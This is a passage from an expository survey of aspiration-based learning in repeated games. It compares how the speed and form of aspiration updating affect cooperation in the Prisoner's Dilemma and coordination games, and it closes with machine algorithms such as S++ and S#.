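Because trembles prevent any outcome from lasting forever, the share of time that the players spend near each resting place no longer depends on where they started. The theorem concerns the limit in which the tremble probability first goes to zero with λ held constant, and then λ goes to zero. In this limit, both players cooperate in almost every round.

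The order matters because the players must have time to settle after each tremble before the next one arrives. With λ = 0.01, A needs hundreds of rounds to settle, so trembles must be further apart than that. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) uses the same rule and method of proof, and explains that when trembles are very rare, the process amounts to a series of jumps between resting places. Each jump consists of one tremble to one player's aspiration, followed by as many undisturbed rounds as the players need to settle again. The probabilities of these jumps alone determine how much time the players spend at each resting place. For example, if half the trembles during mutual defection led to cooperation and one in a thousand led back, the players would spend 99.8% of their time cooperating.

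### How cooperation survives a defection

Suppose both players are cooperating with A = 3 when one of them defects. The table shows one way in which play might continue.

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | Defector's new A | Other player's new A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| 2 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.99 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
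| 4 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| 5 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The defector is satisfied with 4 and would continue, but the other player gets 0 and soon defects too. Both then get 1, far below what they are used to. In round 3 only one switches, and it gets 0 again. In round 5 both have switched, and since 3 is now above both aspirations, they keep cooperating while A climbs back to 3.

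Because aspirations update slowly, mutual defection keeps disappointing both players. One round of it lowers the aspiration level A only from 3 to 2.98, so a payoff of 1 still falls almost 2 short. Both players keep switching actions until they happen to cooperate in the same round.

While their aspirations stay above 2, disappointed players switch actions with probability one half. On average, they then go ten rounds without mutual cooperation, counting the round of the first defection. The original defector gains 1 in that first round but earns only about 20 over the ten, and the other player earns about 12. Each would have earned 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

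*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) compares this pattern to a trigger strategy, under which a player responds to a defection by defecting. GRIM is the harshest such strategy. In the aspiration-based pattern, neither player intends to punish anyone or even needs to know there is another player. The victim defects because a payoff of 0 was disappointing, and the defector eventually stops because a payoff of 1 is disappointing too.

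A lucky defector may collect several payoffs of 4 before the other player reacts, and its aspiration may still be above 3 when cooperation resumes. It may then defect again. But each such episode lowers its aspiration by about 0.1 on average, so a payoff of 3 soon satisfies it.

For cooperation to break down permanently, both aspirations would have to fall close to 1 before the players cooperated in the same round. The two payoffs always add up to at least 2, so it takes at least 69 rounds for both aspirations to fall even from 3 to 2. If disappointed players switch with probability one half throughout, the chance of going that long without mutual cooperation is about 1 in 2,400. With λ = 0.001, the same fall takes at least 693 rounds, and the chance is less than 1 in 10³⁴. This is why the theorem requires λ to go to zero.

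The punishment also depends on the same two players meeting repeatedly. Bendor and colleagues point out that if players meet a new partner from a large population each time, a defector leaves its disappointed victim behind and can keep the gain. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vega Redondo and Palomino, 1996) finds that some cooperation can survive in a population, but always among fewer than half its members. Cooperation also depends on how A moves. According to *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005), players whose A is the average of all their past payoffs cooperate in the long run only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is modest.

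### How players leave mutual defection

Suppose both players have defected for so long that each has A = 1, and a tremble raises one player's A to 1.5. A payoff of 1 is now below that player's A, so it switches to cooperation with probability 0.25 per round. When it switches, it gets 0 and soon returns to defection.

During that failed attempt, the other player got 4 in each round in which it defected alone, and each 4 raised its aspiration A by about 0.03. Mutual defection therefore now gives this player, too, slightly less than it aspires to. After a few more attempts by the first player, the second begins to switch as well, which gives the first some payoffs of 4 and raises its A. At some point both cooperate in the same round. They each get 3, far more than either aspires to, so they have no reason to change. Their aspirations then rise toward 3, taking almost 300 rounds to go from 1.2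 to 2.9.

The attempt fails if both aspirations fall back to 1 before the players cooperate in the same round. With a small λ this decline takes a long time, which gives the players many chances to coordinate. Slow updating therefore supports cooperation by keeping aspirations high after a defection and by keeping players searching after a tremble has made them dissatisfied with mutual defection.

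One-sided exploitation does not last either. Suppose the players' aspirations have settled at 4 and 0, and a tremble raises the exploited player's aspiration to 0.3. That player is no longer satisfied with 0, so it switches to defection, gets 1 and is satisfied. The former exploiter now gets 1 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Both payoffs are far below its aspiration, so it keeps switching, spends half its time on each action and averages 0.5, while the other player averages 2.5. After about 40 rounds, the former exploiter's aspiration has fallen to about 2.84 and the other player's has risen to about 1.03. From then on, mutual defection disappoints both players and mutual cooperation would satisfy both, so they are likely to reach mutual cooperation as before.

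### Coordination and common interest

Karandikar and colleagues prove the same result for games of coordination and common interest. In Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, both outcomes are Nash equilibria. A player who only makes best replies will not leave mutual defection, since cooperating alone yields 0. An aspiration learner sometimes leaves because a tremble has made it dissatisfied with 1, even though it has no reason to expect more from cooperation.

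Coordination games also show why the model needs inertia. Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. If both have A = 3 and choose differently, both are disappointed. Without inertia, both would switch every round, so their actions would never match. With inertia, one of them sometimes switches while the other stays, and then their actions match.

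Chasparis and colleagues show that the result does not depend on having two players and two actions. In coordination games where some outcomes are better for everyone than all the others, players spend as close to all of their time as desired at these outcomes if trembles are rare enough and λ is small enough. Pazgal (1997), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, shows that players with high enough initial aspirations will very probably converge to the outcome that is best for both. This condition resembles the high initial aspiration in Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem, whereas initial aspirations do not matter in the long run in the model of Karandikar and colleagues.

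Efficiency is harder to interpret when the players disagree about which efficient outcome is best. In the game that Napel studied, the first player can propose an equal split, which gives each player 2, or an unequal one, which gives the first player 3 and the second player 1. The second player may refuse the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. In the same double limit, refusals disappear, but either split may prevail. The result depends on how far trembles move each player's aspiration. If trembles are wide under the equal split and narrow under the unequal one, the players can leave the equal split but not the unequal one, so they end up spending almost all their time at the unequal split. The reverse pattern favours the equal split. If trembles are wide everywhere, the players alternate between long periods at each split.

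Napel also simulated the game far from the limits, with λ = 0.2 and a tremble in one update out of twenty. Over 20 million rounds, the players split equally in 62% of rounds, split unequally in 37%, and disagreed in only 1.5%. So the prediction of efficiency can hold even when trembles are frequent and aspirations move fairly fast, at least in this game.

In further simulations, a player earned more if its own aspiration moved more slowly, because the other player then tended to give in first. A player also earned more if its own aspiration trembled more often. An upward tremble can lead a player to challenge the split it likes less, while a downward tremble during its preferred split usually changes nothing.

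### Aspirations that match the payoffs they produce

Before the model with moving aspirations, Bendor and colleagues kept A fixed while the players learned, but required it to equal the average payoff that the players would get in the long run with that A. They call this an equilibrium with consistent aspirations. This approach identifies levels of A that the players would have no reason to change, without modelling how A changes. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, describe such aspirations as socially inherited or slow to evolve, so A might stay constant for one generation and reflect the experience of earlier ones.

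The players learn by a general rule that includes Bush–Mosteller learning. Each player also trembles with small probability, restarting with randomly chosen action probabilities. Bendor and colleagues require consistency to hold in the limit as trembles become rare. Without trembles, any pair of actions would qualify, since players who begin with aspirations equal to their payoffs would never have a reason to switch.

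Mutual cooperation in the example dilemma passes this test. Suppose A is 2.97 for both players. Mutual cooperation is then the only outcome that satisfies both, so they cooperate almost all the time if trembles are rare. Trembles pull their average payoff slightly below 3, and at some tremble probability that average is exactly 2.97. The same reasoning works for 2.99, 2.999 and so on, with ever rarer trembles, so in the limit both A and the average payoff are 3. The players have settled on an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

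Bendor and colleagues extend this to any efficient pair of actions that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. For asymmetric games, they prove only a weaker form of consistency, in which A and the average payoff become equal only in the limit. The lopsided outcomes of the example dilemma are efficient but do not qualify, because the exploited player gets 0 when it could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

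Consistency also excludes most inefficient averages. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2. But if A = 2 for both, mutual cooperation is again the only outcome that satisfies both, so they would eventually cooperate and earn 3, which doesn't match their aspiration of 2. The general theorem excludes any pair of average payoffs if some single outcome would be better for both players and neither player's average equals one of that player's stage-game payoffs. Like the convergence theorem for Bush–Mosteller learners, this theorem concerns the very long run.

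The second condition leaves open the case of mutual defection, because its payoff of 1 is in the table. If A = 1, mutual defection gives each player exactly what it aspires to. As with Bush–Mosteller learners at A = 0.5, a single tremble can lead from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but only a tremble by both players can lead back. With A fixed at 1, the players therefore spend nearly all their time defecting, so an aspiration of 1 is also consistent, at least in the weaker sense.

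So the two approaches disagree about mutual defection. The next table compares their predictions, using the same coordination game as above.

| Game | Slowly moving A | Fixed A that matches the average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Example dilemma | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| Stag Hunt | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| Coordination game paying 3, 1 or 0 | Both choose the first action | Both choose the first action |

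The difference arises because a moving aspiration A rises toward 3 during a spell of cooperation. Players with a fixed aspiration of 1 are still satisfied when they fall back to mutual defection and receive 1, even after a thousand rounds of receiving 3. Players whose aspirations have risen are dissatisfied with 1, so they move away from mutual defection.

In the coordination game, the worse equilibrium is unstable even when A is fixed at 1. If one player trembles to the first action, both get 0, so the other player is also disappointed and may switch to the first action before the one who trembled switches back. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and so has no reason to switch to cooperation.

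Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray came closer to a moving aspiration in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001). In that model, players keep A fixed for many rounds, adjust it toward the average payoff of those rounds, and repeat. If they settle on a single pair of actions, it is either efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can hurt the other by deviating. Mutual defection in the example dilemma is protected, because a player who stops defecting raises the other's payoff from 1 to 4. The worse equilibrium of the coordination game is not protected, because a deviation reduces the other player's payoff from 1 to 0. Players who start with low aspirations may stay with mutual defection, so the initial aspirations still matter.

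Both approaches fit small groups best. Bendor and colleagues note that restoring cooperation after a defection requires all the disappointed players to switch together, which becomes exponentially less likely as the group grows. If each switches with probability one half, two players switch together in one round out of four, and ten players in about one out of a thousand. In a large group, one player's defection barely affects the others, so it hardly disappoints them. With infinitely many players, cooperation disappears and only Nash equilibria can last.

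### Where A comes to rest

In the example dilemma, slowly moving aspirations stay near 3 most of the time. This is the payoff from mutual cooperation, between the equilibrium payoff of 1 and the highest payoff of 4. Trembles keep disturbing A, but it keeps returning to near 3.

The result of the updating rule depends on the other player, as we can see by replacing that player with a machine that always plays the same action. The rule itself is not designed to produce 3 or cooperation.

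| Other player | Action the learner settles on | A stays near |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that always cooperates | Defect | 4 |
| Machine that always defects | Defect | 1 |
| Another learner of the same kind | Cooperate | 3 |

Against a machine that always cooperates, a learner with an aspiration A of about 3 will eventually have an upward tremble, try defection and get 4. The machine keeps cooperating, so the learner is not disappointed again and keeps defecting, and A rises to 4. Against a machine that always defects, both payoffs disappoint a learner with an aspiration of about 3. It switches between actions until A has fallen close to 1, then stays with defection. Pavlov's aspiration never falls, so it would keep cooperating every other round.

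In both cases the learner ends up with its best reply, as it would in any choice problem where each action always gives the same payoff. Bendor and colleagues likewise find that, with a single player and no randomness in the environment, consistent aspirations always lead to the highest possible payoff. They conclude that their players fail to make best replies to each other because of the interaction, not because the learning rule is poor. A learner who defects against another learner gets 4 for a while, but the other player's disappointment ends this before A can rise far above 3.

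## How the speed and form of aspiration updating change the outcome

Letting aspirations adjust does not always lead to cooperation. In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Macy and Flache let the aspiration level A move by habituation and concluded that this destabilises mutual cooperation and stabilises mutual defection. Their players respond to payoffs differently from the players in Karandikar and colleagues' model. Other models vary how fast A moves or whose payoffs it follows, and their results range from full cooperation to none.

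### Habituation in the Bush–Mosteller model

Macy and Flache used the example dilemma and two identical Bush–Mosteller learners with a habituation rate of λ. With A fixed at 2 and a learning rate of l = 0.5, such learners nearly always cooperate after a few hundred rounds. When A could move, Macy and Flache found that it did not settle in the workable range between 1 and 3 by itself.

Each round of mutual cooperation raises A toward 3, so the payoff of 3 exceeds A by less and reinforces cooperation more weakly. Suppose A starts at 2, both players cooperate with probability 0.9, l = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. Even during a very long run of mutual cooperation, each player's probability of defecting falls from 10% but levels off at 1.1%. One of the two will therefore defect about once every 45 rounds. If A stayed at 2, the probability would keep shrinking toward zero, and the pair might never defect again.

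By the time one player defects, A is close to 3. The cooperator gets 0, which halves its probability of cooperating. The defector gets 4, which lowers its probability of cooperating to about 0.82.

Mutual defection pulls A down toward 1, where a payoff of 1 no longer falls short of it. A lone cooperator still gets 0 and cooperates less often afterward, while the defector gets 4 and defects more often. With A at 1, two players with any equal probability of cooperating therefore drift toward defection on average. Occasional payoffs of 3 and 4 keep A from staying at 1. If l and λ are both small, the average motion settles where each player cooperates with probability 1/3 and A equals the average payoff of 1.67. Mutual defection then occurs in four rounds out of nine.

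The damage depends on how fast A changes compared with the choice probabilities. With λ = 0.01 in the same example, a long run of mutual cooperation would cut the probability of defecting to less than a billionth of its initial value, and cooperation would be nearly certain before A got close to 3.

Habituation causes similar problems in coordination games. In the simulations in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, it moved many agents' aspirations out of the range in which they could learn, and their behaviour became random.

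### Inertia and the strength of the response

The players in Karandikar and colleagues' model avoid this problem because they repeat an action even if its payoff only just meets A. A payoff equal to A leaves a Bush–Mosteller learner's probabilities unchanged, so any remaining probability of defecting persists. Izquierdo and colleagues also point out that the theorems predicting cooperation assume inertia, which Macy and Flache's learners lack.

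However, Masuda and Nakamura found high levels of cooperation among players without inertia, using their steeper tanh stimulus and a T of 5 instead of 4. When they ran Macy and Flache's version for 1,000 rounds with various learning and habituation rates, it produced much less cooperation.

In their own version, the steepness β had to be at least about 2.7. Suppose β = 3, λ = 0.1 and A starts at 2.25, the average of the four payoffs. Five rounds of mutual cooperation then reduce a player's probability of defecting from one half to less than one in a million, while A rises only to 2.56, so the players commit to cooperation before habituation can weaken the reinforcement. In the simulations, players established cooperation within 100 rounds, and it survived with some losses even when they took the wrong action 10% of the time.

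Letting the aspiration level A move also corrects two of Pavlov's weaknesses. With λ = 0.3, Masuda and Nakamura's learner earned about 1 per round against an unconditional defector, where Pavlov would earn 0.5. Against an unconditional cooperator it earned more than 4.5, compared with Pavlov's 4. It did less well against tit-for-tat, cooperating in only about half the rounds and earning 2.5, where steady cooperation would have earned 3.

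### Fast updating, round by round

A strong response does not help if A moves too fast. The next table shows the players with inertia again, who switch with a probability of half the shortfall, capped at one half. Both have A = 3 and are cooperating when the first player defects. The actions in the first four rounds are the same as in the earlier example with λ = 0.01, but now λ = 0.5.

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | First player's new A | Second player's new A |
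|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.06 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.53 | 0.91 |
| 6 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| 7 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| 8 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

With slow updating, mutual defection in round 4 disappointed both players, and both switched to cooperation in round 5. With faster updating, two payoffs of 0 lower the second player's aspiration to 0.63 by the end of round 3, so a payoff of 1 satisfies that player in round 4. The first player is still disappointed but happens not to switch, and its aspiration soon falls close to 1. After round 8, the chance that the first player ever switches again is about one in eight.

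If the first player had tried cooperating in round 5, it would have received 0, and its aspiration would have halved. The second player would have received 4, and a return to mutual defection would then have left that player dissatisfied instead. Fast updating tends to leave only one player dissatisfied at a time, but both have to switch in the same round to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

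In the extreme case, λ = 1, A is the previous round's payoff. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999), in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, studied this rule under the name YESTERDAY, for players who always switch when disappointed. Suppose two such players are cooperating in the example dilemma and one defects by mistake. Their payoffs then cycle through 4 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 4, and 1 and 1. In each round of mutual defection, the player who just got 0 is satisfied with a payoff of 1, while the player who just got 4 is disappointed. The two average 1.5 each and never cooperate in the same round until someone makes another mistake.

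Posch and colleagues also analysed a version called FARAWAY, in which A moves extremely slowly. According to Masuda and Nakamura's summary, FARAWAY players cooperate if T is not too large, while YESTERDAY players have difficulty cooperating. Posch and colleagues' results suggest that, in many kinds of interaction, a rule based only on a player's own payoff is not enough for satisficing to become optimising.

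### Speed limits and initial aspirations

Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation Facilitated by Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Aspiration Levels*, calculated how fast A can move before players become unable to leave mutual defection. Their players have no inertia. If both start with A below P and defect, they remain satisfied, and A converges to P. Only a mistake can disturb them. With λ = 0.1 in the example dilemma, a single mistake leads to cooperation as follows:

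1. Both players have A close to 1 when one cooperates by mistake. It gets 0 and the other gets 4, so their aspirations become 0.9 and 1.3.
2. Both defect and get 1. This satisfies the player who made the mistake and disappoints the other.
3. The disappointed player tries cooperating and gets 0, while the player who made the mistake gets 4. Their aspirations are now 1.14 and 1.22.
4. Both defect and get 1, which is below both aspirations. Both switch to cooperation and get 3 from then on.

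This works only if the payoff of 0 in step 3 leaves that player's aspiration above P. Tanabe and Masuda show that this requires

(1 − λ)² > (P − S)/(T − P).

In the example dilemma, λ must be below about 0.42. With λ = 0.5, the aspiration falls to 0.875 in step 3, so only one player switches after step 4, and the players take turns exploiting each other indefinitely.

Established cooperation can survive faster updating. If one of two cooperating players defects by mistake, the other's aspiration falls from 3 to 3(1 − λ), which is above 1 as long as λ is below 2/3. The next round of mutual defection then disappoints both players, and they return to cooperation. When λ is between 0.42 and 0.67, the initial aspirations therefore determine the outcome. A pair that starts with aspirations between P and R cooperates from early on and recovers from mistakes, while a pair that starts in satisfied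 defection does not reach cooperation after a single mistake.

Very slow updating also makes initial aspirations matter, though only for a time. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, the updating rate λ had to exceed about 0.03 for the starting value of the aspiration level A to stop having an influence within 1,000 rounds. Karandikar and colleagues proved that slowly moving aspirations lead to cooperation from any starting point, but their theorem concerns much longer periods.

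Tanabe and Masuda also let λ and the initial aspiration evolve. They simulated 500 players, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Every pair played 200 rounds per generation, with a 2% error rate. At the start, no player updated their aspiration, and all aspirations were below S. Selection first favoured updating, because players who updated could reach cooperation after a mistake. Tanabe and Masuda predicted analytically that λ would rise to about 0.15, slightly below the limit of 0.18 for these payoffs. Initial aspirations rose more slowly. In the run they describe, players who started above P appeared after about 350,000 generations and quickly took over. Without updating, selection would not have raised initial aspirations above P.

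### Running averages and remembered maxima

In *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, In-Koo Cho and Akihiko Matsui assume that a disappointed player switches with positive probability, and they set the player's aspiration, A, to the running average of the player's payoffs. A updates quickly at first and slowly later because the newest payoff has a weight of about 1/10 after ten rounds and 1/1,000 after a thousand.

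A simple case suggests why cooperation lasts under this rule only if the gain from defecting is modest. Suppose one player's A is slightly above 3, the other's is between 1 and 3, and a disappointed player switches actions with probability one half. Mutual cooperation satisfies only the player with the lower aspiration, so the other keeps switching to defection. In the example dilemma, the player with the higher aspiration averages 2.17 per round, so its A falls below 3 and the pair can settle on cooperation. If T were 7 instead of 4, that player would average 3.17 per round. Its A could then stay above 3, and mutual cooperation would still disappoint it.

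Basing aspirations only on the best past payoff would make this worse. In *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, the aspiration level A depends on the highest payoff the player has received. That works well when the same outcome is best for everyone, but in the example dilemma, a player who had once received 4 would aspire to 4 from then on, and mutual cooperation could never satisfy it.

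### Comparing with other people's payoffs

A player can also base its aspiration on what others earn. Vega Redondo and Palomino studied a large population whose members meet a new partner every round and share one aspiration, which follows a population statistic such as the average payoff. Players who earn less than this aspiration switch actions at a rate that increases with their shortfall. The process converges under fairly general conditions.

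The example dilemma shows why fewer than half the players end up cooperating. If a share c of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2c. A cooperator who meets a defector falls short of this average by 1 + 2c, while a defector who meets a defector falls short by only 2c, so the cooperator is quicker to switch. The numbers switching in each direction can therefore balance only if defectors outnumber cooperators. If the switching rate is proportional to the shortfall, a quarter of the population cooperates and A settles at 1.5.

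The result changes if players keep the same partner. *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels* (Oechssler, 2001) sets A equal to the current population average and has players follow win-stay, lose-shift. This rule yields cooperation in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and quantity competition between firms. In the example dilemma, one cooperating pair is enough to raise the average above 1. Both players in every mutually defecting pair are then disappointed and switch to cooperation together. If one player is exploiting another, the victim switches to defection, and the pair moves to cooperation a round later. Mutual cooperators stay satisfied because the population average cannot exceed 3. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) applies a similar norm to firms, whose profit aspirations must in the long run at least match the average profit in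 the economy.

*Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) models players who meet new partners each round. Each player compares their last payoff with one other person's and switches actions if theirs was lower, so nobody needs to know the population average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone ends up cooperating if that other person is also the player's next partner, and defecting if it is a randomly chosen third party.

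When players compare their last payoff with their next partner's, at most one of the two switches, and one-sided defection gradually disappears. Nearly everyone's last payoff is then either 3, from mutual cooperation, or 1, from mutual defection. If a player who got 3 meets one who got 1, the player who got 1 switches to cooperation and both cooperate. Only pairs in which both got 1 keep defecting, so if 20% of players got 1 in one round, about 4% will in the next.

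When players compare themselves with a third party, their switches are not coordinated with their next partner's. A defector who switches to cooperation may then meet a defector, who gets 4, and anyone who compares themselves with that payoff has a reason to switch. If half the population cooperates at the start, 37.5% do after one round and 31% after two, and the share keeps falling toward zero.

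Posch also tested the partner comparison against players who always defect. Some cooperation persists as long as defectors make up less than half the population. Rare defectors earn less than the learners when 2R > T + P, the same condition under which Pavlov resists defectors.

### Copying neighbours

Rising aspirations can also undermine cooperation after it has spread. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) gave changing aspirations to players who copy their neighbours on a square grid, as in the model of Liu and colleagues. Half of the 10,000 players started as cooperators. A disappointed player picks a neighbour at random and is more likely to copy its action if the neighbour earned more. The player's aspiration, A, then moves 1% of the way toward its total payoff from its four games. The payoffs are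 R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, so a cooperator surrounded by cooperators gets 4.

The initial aspiration largely decided the outcome:

- With A initially at 0, nobody was ever dissatisfied, and half the players went on cooperating. At 0.8, 47% did.
- With A initially at 1.6, cooperators almost disappeared when b was below 1.6, but more than 20% of players cooperated when b was above 1.6.
- With A initially at 2.4 or more, cooperators could hardly survive for any b above 1.

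With an initial aspiration A of 1.6 and b = 1.2, cooperators at first formed growing clusters. But players inside a cluster received 4 every round, enough to raise A above 3 in 88 rounds. After that, a single defecting neighbour reduced a cooperator's total to 3 and made it dissatisfied, so it might copy the defector. Its defection then made other cooperators dissatisfied, and defection spread through the clusters. With the fixed intermediate aspirations studied by Liu and colleagues, almost everyone could end up cooperating.

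Some cooperators survived when the temptation to defect, b, was higher, because the higher payoff satisfied certain defectors. A defector with one cooperating neighbour gets b. At b = 1.7, this meets its aspiration of 1.6, and it stops switching strategy. At b = 1.2, it remains dissatisfied and alternates between cooperation and defection. Its neighbours' payoffs then fluctuate, their aspirations rise above their lower payoffs, and they begin to switch too. Shi and colleagues found that cooperators were certain to survive at b = 1.2 only if they made up more than 99% of the initial population.

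High aspirations have different effects in the grid model and the two-player models because disappointed players respond differently. In the two-player models, when two defectors are disappointed with a payoff of 1 and switch actions, both start cooperating. On the grid, a disappointed player can only copy a neighbour, so it cannot start cooperating if all its neighbours defect.

### Assumptions and outcomes

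The table compares the assumptions behind these results for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | What A follows | Speed of updating | Inertia | Relies on trembles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karandikar and colleagues | Own payoffs | Slow | Yes | Yes | Cooperation in almost every round |
| Macy and Flache | Own payoffs | Constant rate | No | No | Unstable cooperation |
| Masuda and Nakamura | Own payoffs | Slow to moderate | No | No | Mostly cooperation if the response is strong |
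| Tanabe and Masuda, low initial A | Own payoffs | Slow to moderate | No | Yes | Cooperation after a mistake |
| Posch and colleagues, YESTERDAY | Own last payoff | Immediate | No | No | Little cooperation |
| *Learning aspiration in repeated games* | Own average payoff | Slower over time | Yes | No | Cooperation if the gain from defecting is modest |
| Vega Redondo and Palomino | Population statistic | Continual | Yes | No | Fewer than half cooperate |
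| Oechssler | Population average | Immediate | No | No | Cooperation |
| Posch, next partner | Partner's last payoff | Immediate | No | No | Cooperation |
| Posch, third party | Random player's last payoff | Immediate | No | No | Defection |
| Shi and colleagues | Own payoffs | Slow | Yes | No | Depends on initial A |

The players in all these models have the same payoffs. In *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024) study players who differ in their endowments and in how productive their contributions are. They compare aspiration-driven learning, which uses only a player's own information, with payoff-driven rules, which require knowledge of other players' strategies that often cannot be inferred even from a full record of past moves. Aspiration-driven learning led to more cooperation over a wide range of inequality. High aspirations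 favoured cooperation when the more productive players also had the larger endowments.

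## Aspiration rules built for machines

Engineers can choose a learning program's aspiration rule to obtain a particular long-run outcome, such as mutual cooperation, a Nash equilibrium or a result specified by a user.

### The S-algorithm

*Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters, 2001) studied a version of Karandikar and colleagues' model without random trembles. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended it to more players and actions. As before, satisfied players repeat their last action and the aspiration level A moves by habituation, but a disappointed player picks its next action uniformly at random from all available actions. Later papers call this rule the S-algorithm.

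Without trembles, players who have settled never change their actions, so their initial aspirations matter. Suppose two players start the example dilemma with A = 6 and a habituation rate of λ = 0.01. No payoff satisfies them at first, so they act at random and their aspirations fall. After about 130 rounds, A is close to 3 for both. Once A is just below 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. Starting from mutual defection, they then need eight rounds on average to cooperate in the same round, and A hardly changes in that time. If both players instead start with A = 1 and defect, they are satisfied immediately and defect forever.

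Stimpson and Goodrich tested the algorithm in a larger dilemma, where each player divides M units between a private goal and a group goal. Average payoffs run from 0, if everyone gives nothing to the group, to 1, if everyone gives everything. With two players and high initial aspirations, the average stayed fairly high even for M = 20, though the players increasingly settled just short of full cooperation. With ten players and moderate values of M, the average fell toward 0.5, the expected result of random choice. Random search is less likely to find full cooperation as the game grows. Two players choosing at random with M = 10 fully cooperate in one round out of 121 on average, and ten players with M = 1 do so in one out of 1,024.

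Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, usually ended with everyone defecting in this game. Learners that tried to predict the other players' actions did no better. The gain from defecting is the same whatever the others do, so the predictions did not change the learners' choices.

Crandall and Goodrich (2008) showed in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* that the S-algorithm does not always secure the payoff a player could guarantee itself. In the example dilemma, a player that starts with an aspiration of A = 0 and cooperates is satisfied with a payoff of 0 against a constant defector, although defecting would guarantee it 1. Their modified algorithm, SALT, adds trembles and learns to direct them toward aspirations that have led to high payoffs. They prove that its average payoff is almost always close to or above the guaranteed level, whoever the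 other players are. Two SALT players also reach nearly efficient outcomes in most games, whatever their initial aspirations.

### From actions to strategies

Later algorithms used aspirations to choose among whole strategies. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) studied one called S++, which computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs. Some try to exploit the other player, some propose a fair arrangement, and some just learn. S++ estimates the highest payoff each strategy could achieve and discards those whose estimate is below its aspiration level, A. It follows one of the remaining strategies for several rounds, moves A toward the average payoff of those rounds, and repeats the process.

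Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in two-player games where each player has two actions. They used six performance measures and games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ had an average rank of 1.2, the S-algorithm 6.4, and win-stay, lose-shift 17.6. Win-stay, lose-shift does well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but adapts poorly to other games and players.

S++ does not seek cooperation for its own sake. In Chicken, two S++ players first tried to exploit each other and turned to fair strategies when that failed. Against a player that always bullied, S++ learned to give in, which was its best reply. It also learned to exploit one of the weaker learning algorithms, something the S-algorithm did not do consistently. S++ persisted until the other learner gave in because it discarded strategies with low potential.

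S++ did not consistently establish cooperation with people, so Crandall and colleagues let it exchange messages with the other player. The resulting algorithm, S#, picked from 19 kinds of message, including threats, praise and proposals, and favoured strategies that fitted the other player's latest proposal. In its final test, with 66 participants and three games, messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. People sometimes defected after cooperation had begun, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and many broke promises.

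### Trial and error with moods

Crandall and colleagues evaluated S# by simulation and experiment. For another family of rules, researchers have proved theorems about which outcome the players reach. Under these rules, each player has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff that serves as its aspiration level A, and a mood. A content player usually repeats its benchmark action and occasionally experiments. A discontent player tries random actions until it accepts one, and is more likely to accept an action with a high payoff. The accepted action and its payoff become the new benchmarks.

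*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) describes a rule in which a content player experiments with a small probability ε. The player adopts the new action only if its payoff rises, and then only with some probability. Otherwise it returns to its benchmark action. If its payoff changes because of someone else, it waits another round before reacting, in a transitional mood called "watchful" or "hopeful". It becomes discontent after two rounds below A and raises A after two rounds above it. Pradelski and Young give the example of a commuter who occasionally tries a new route but starts searching in earnest only after the usual one has been slow for several days.

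Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, use only two moods. If a content player's action or payoff differs from its benchmark even once, the player usually becomes discontent. This happens after its own experiments as well, whether they succeed or fail. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability of accepting a payoff u is

ε^(1 − u).

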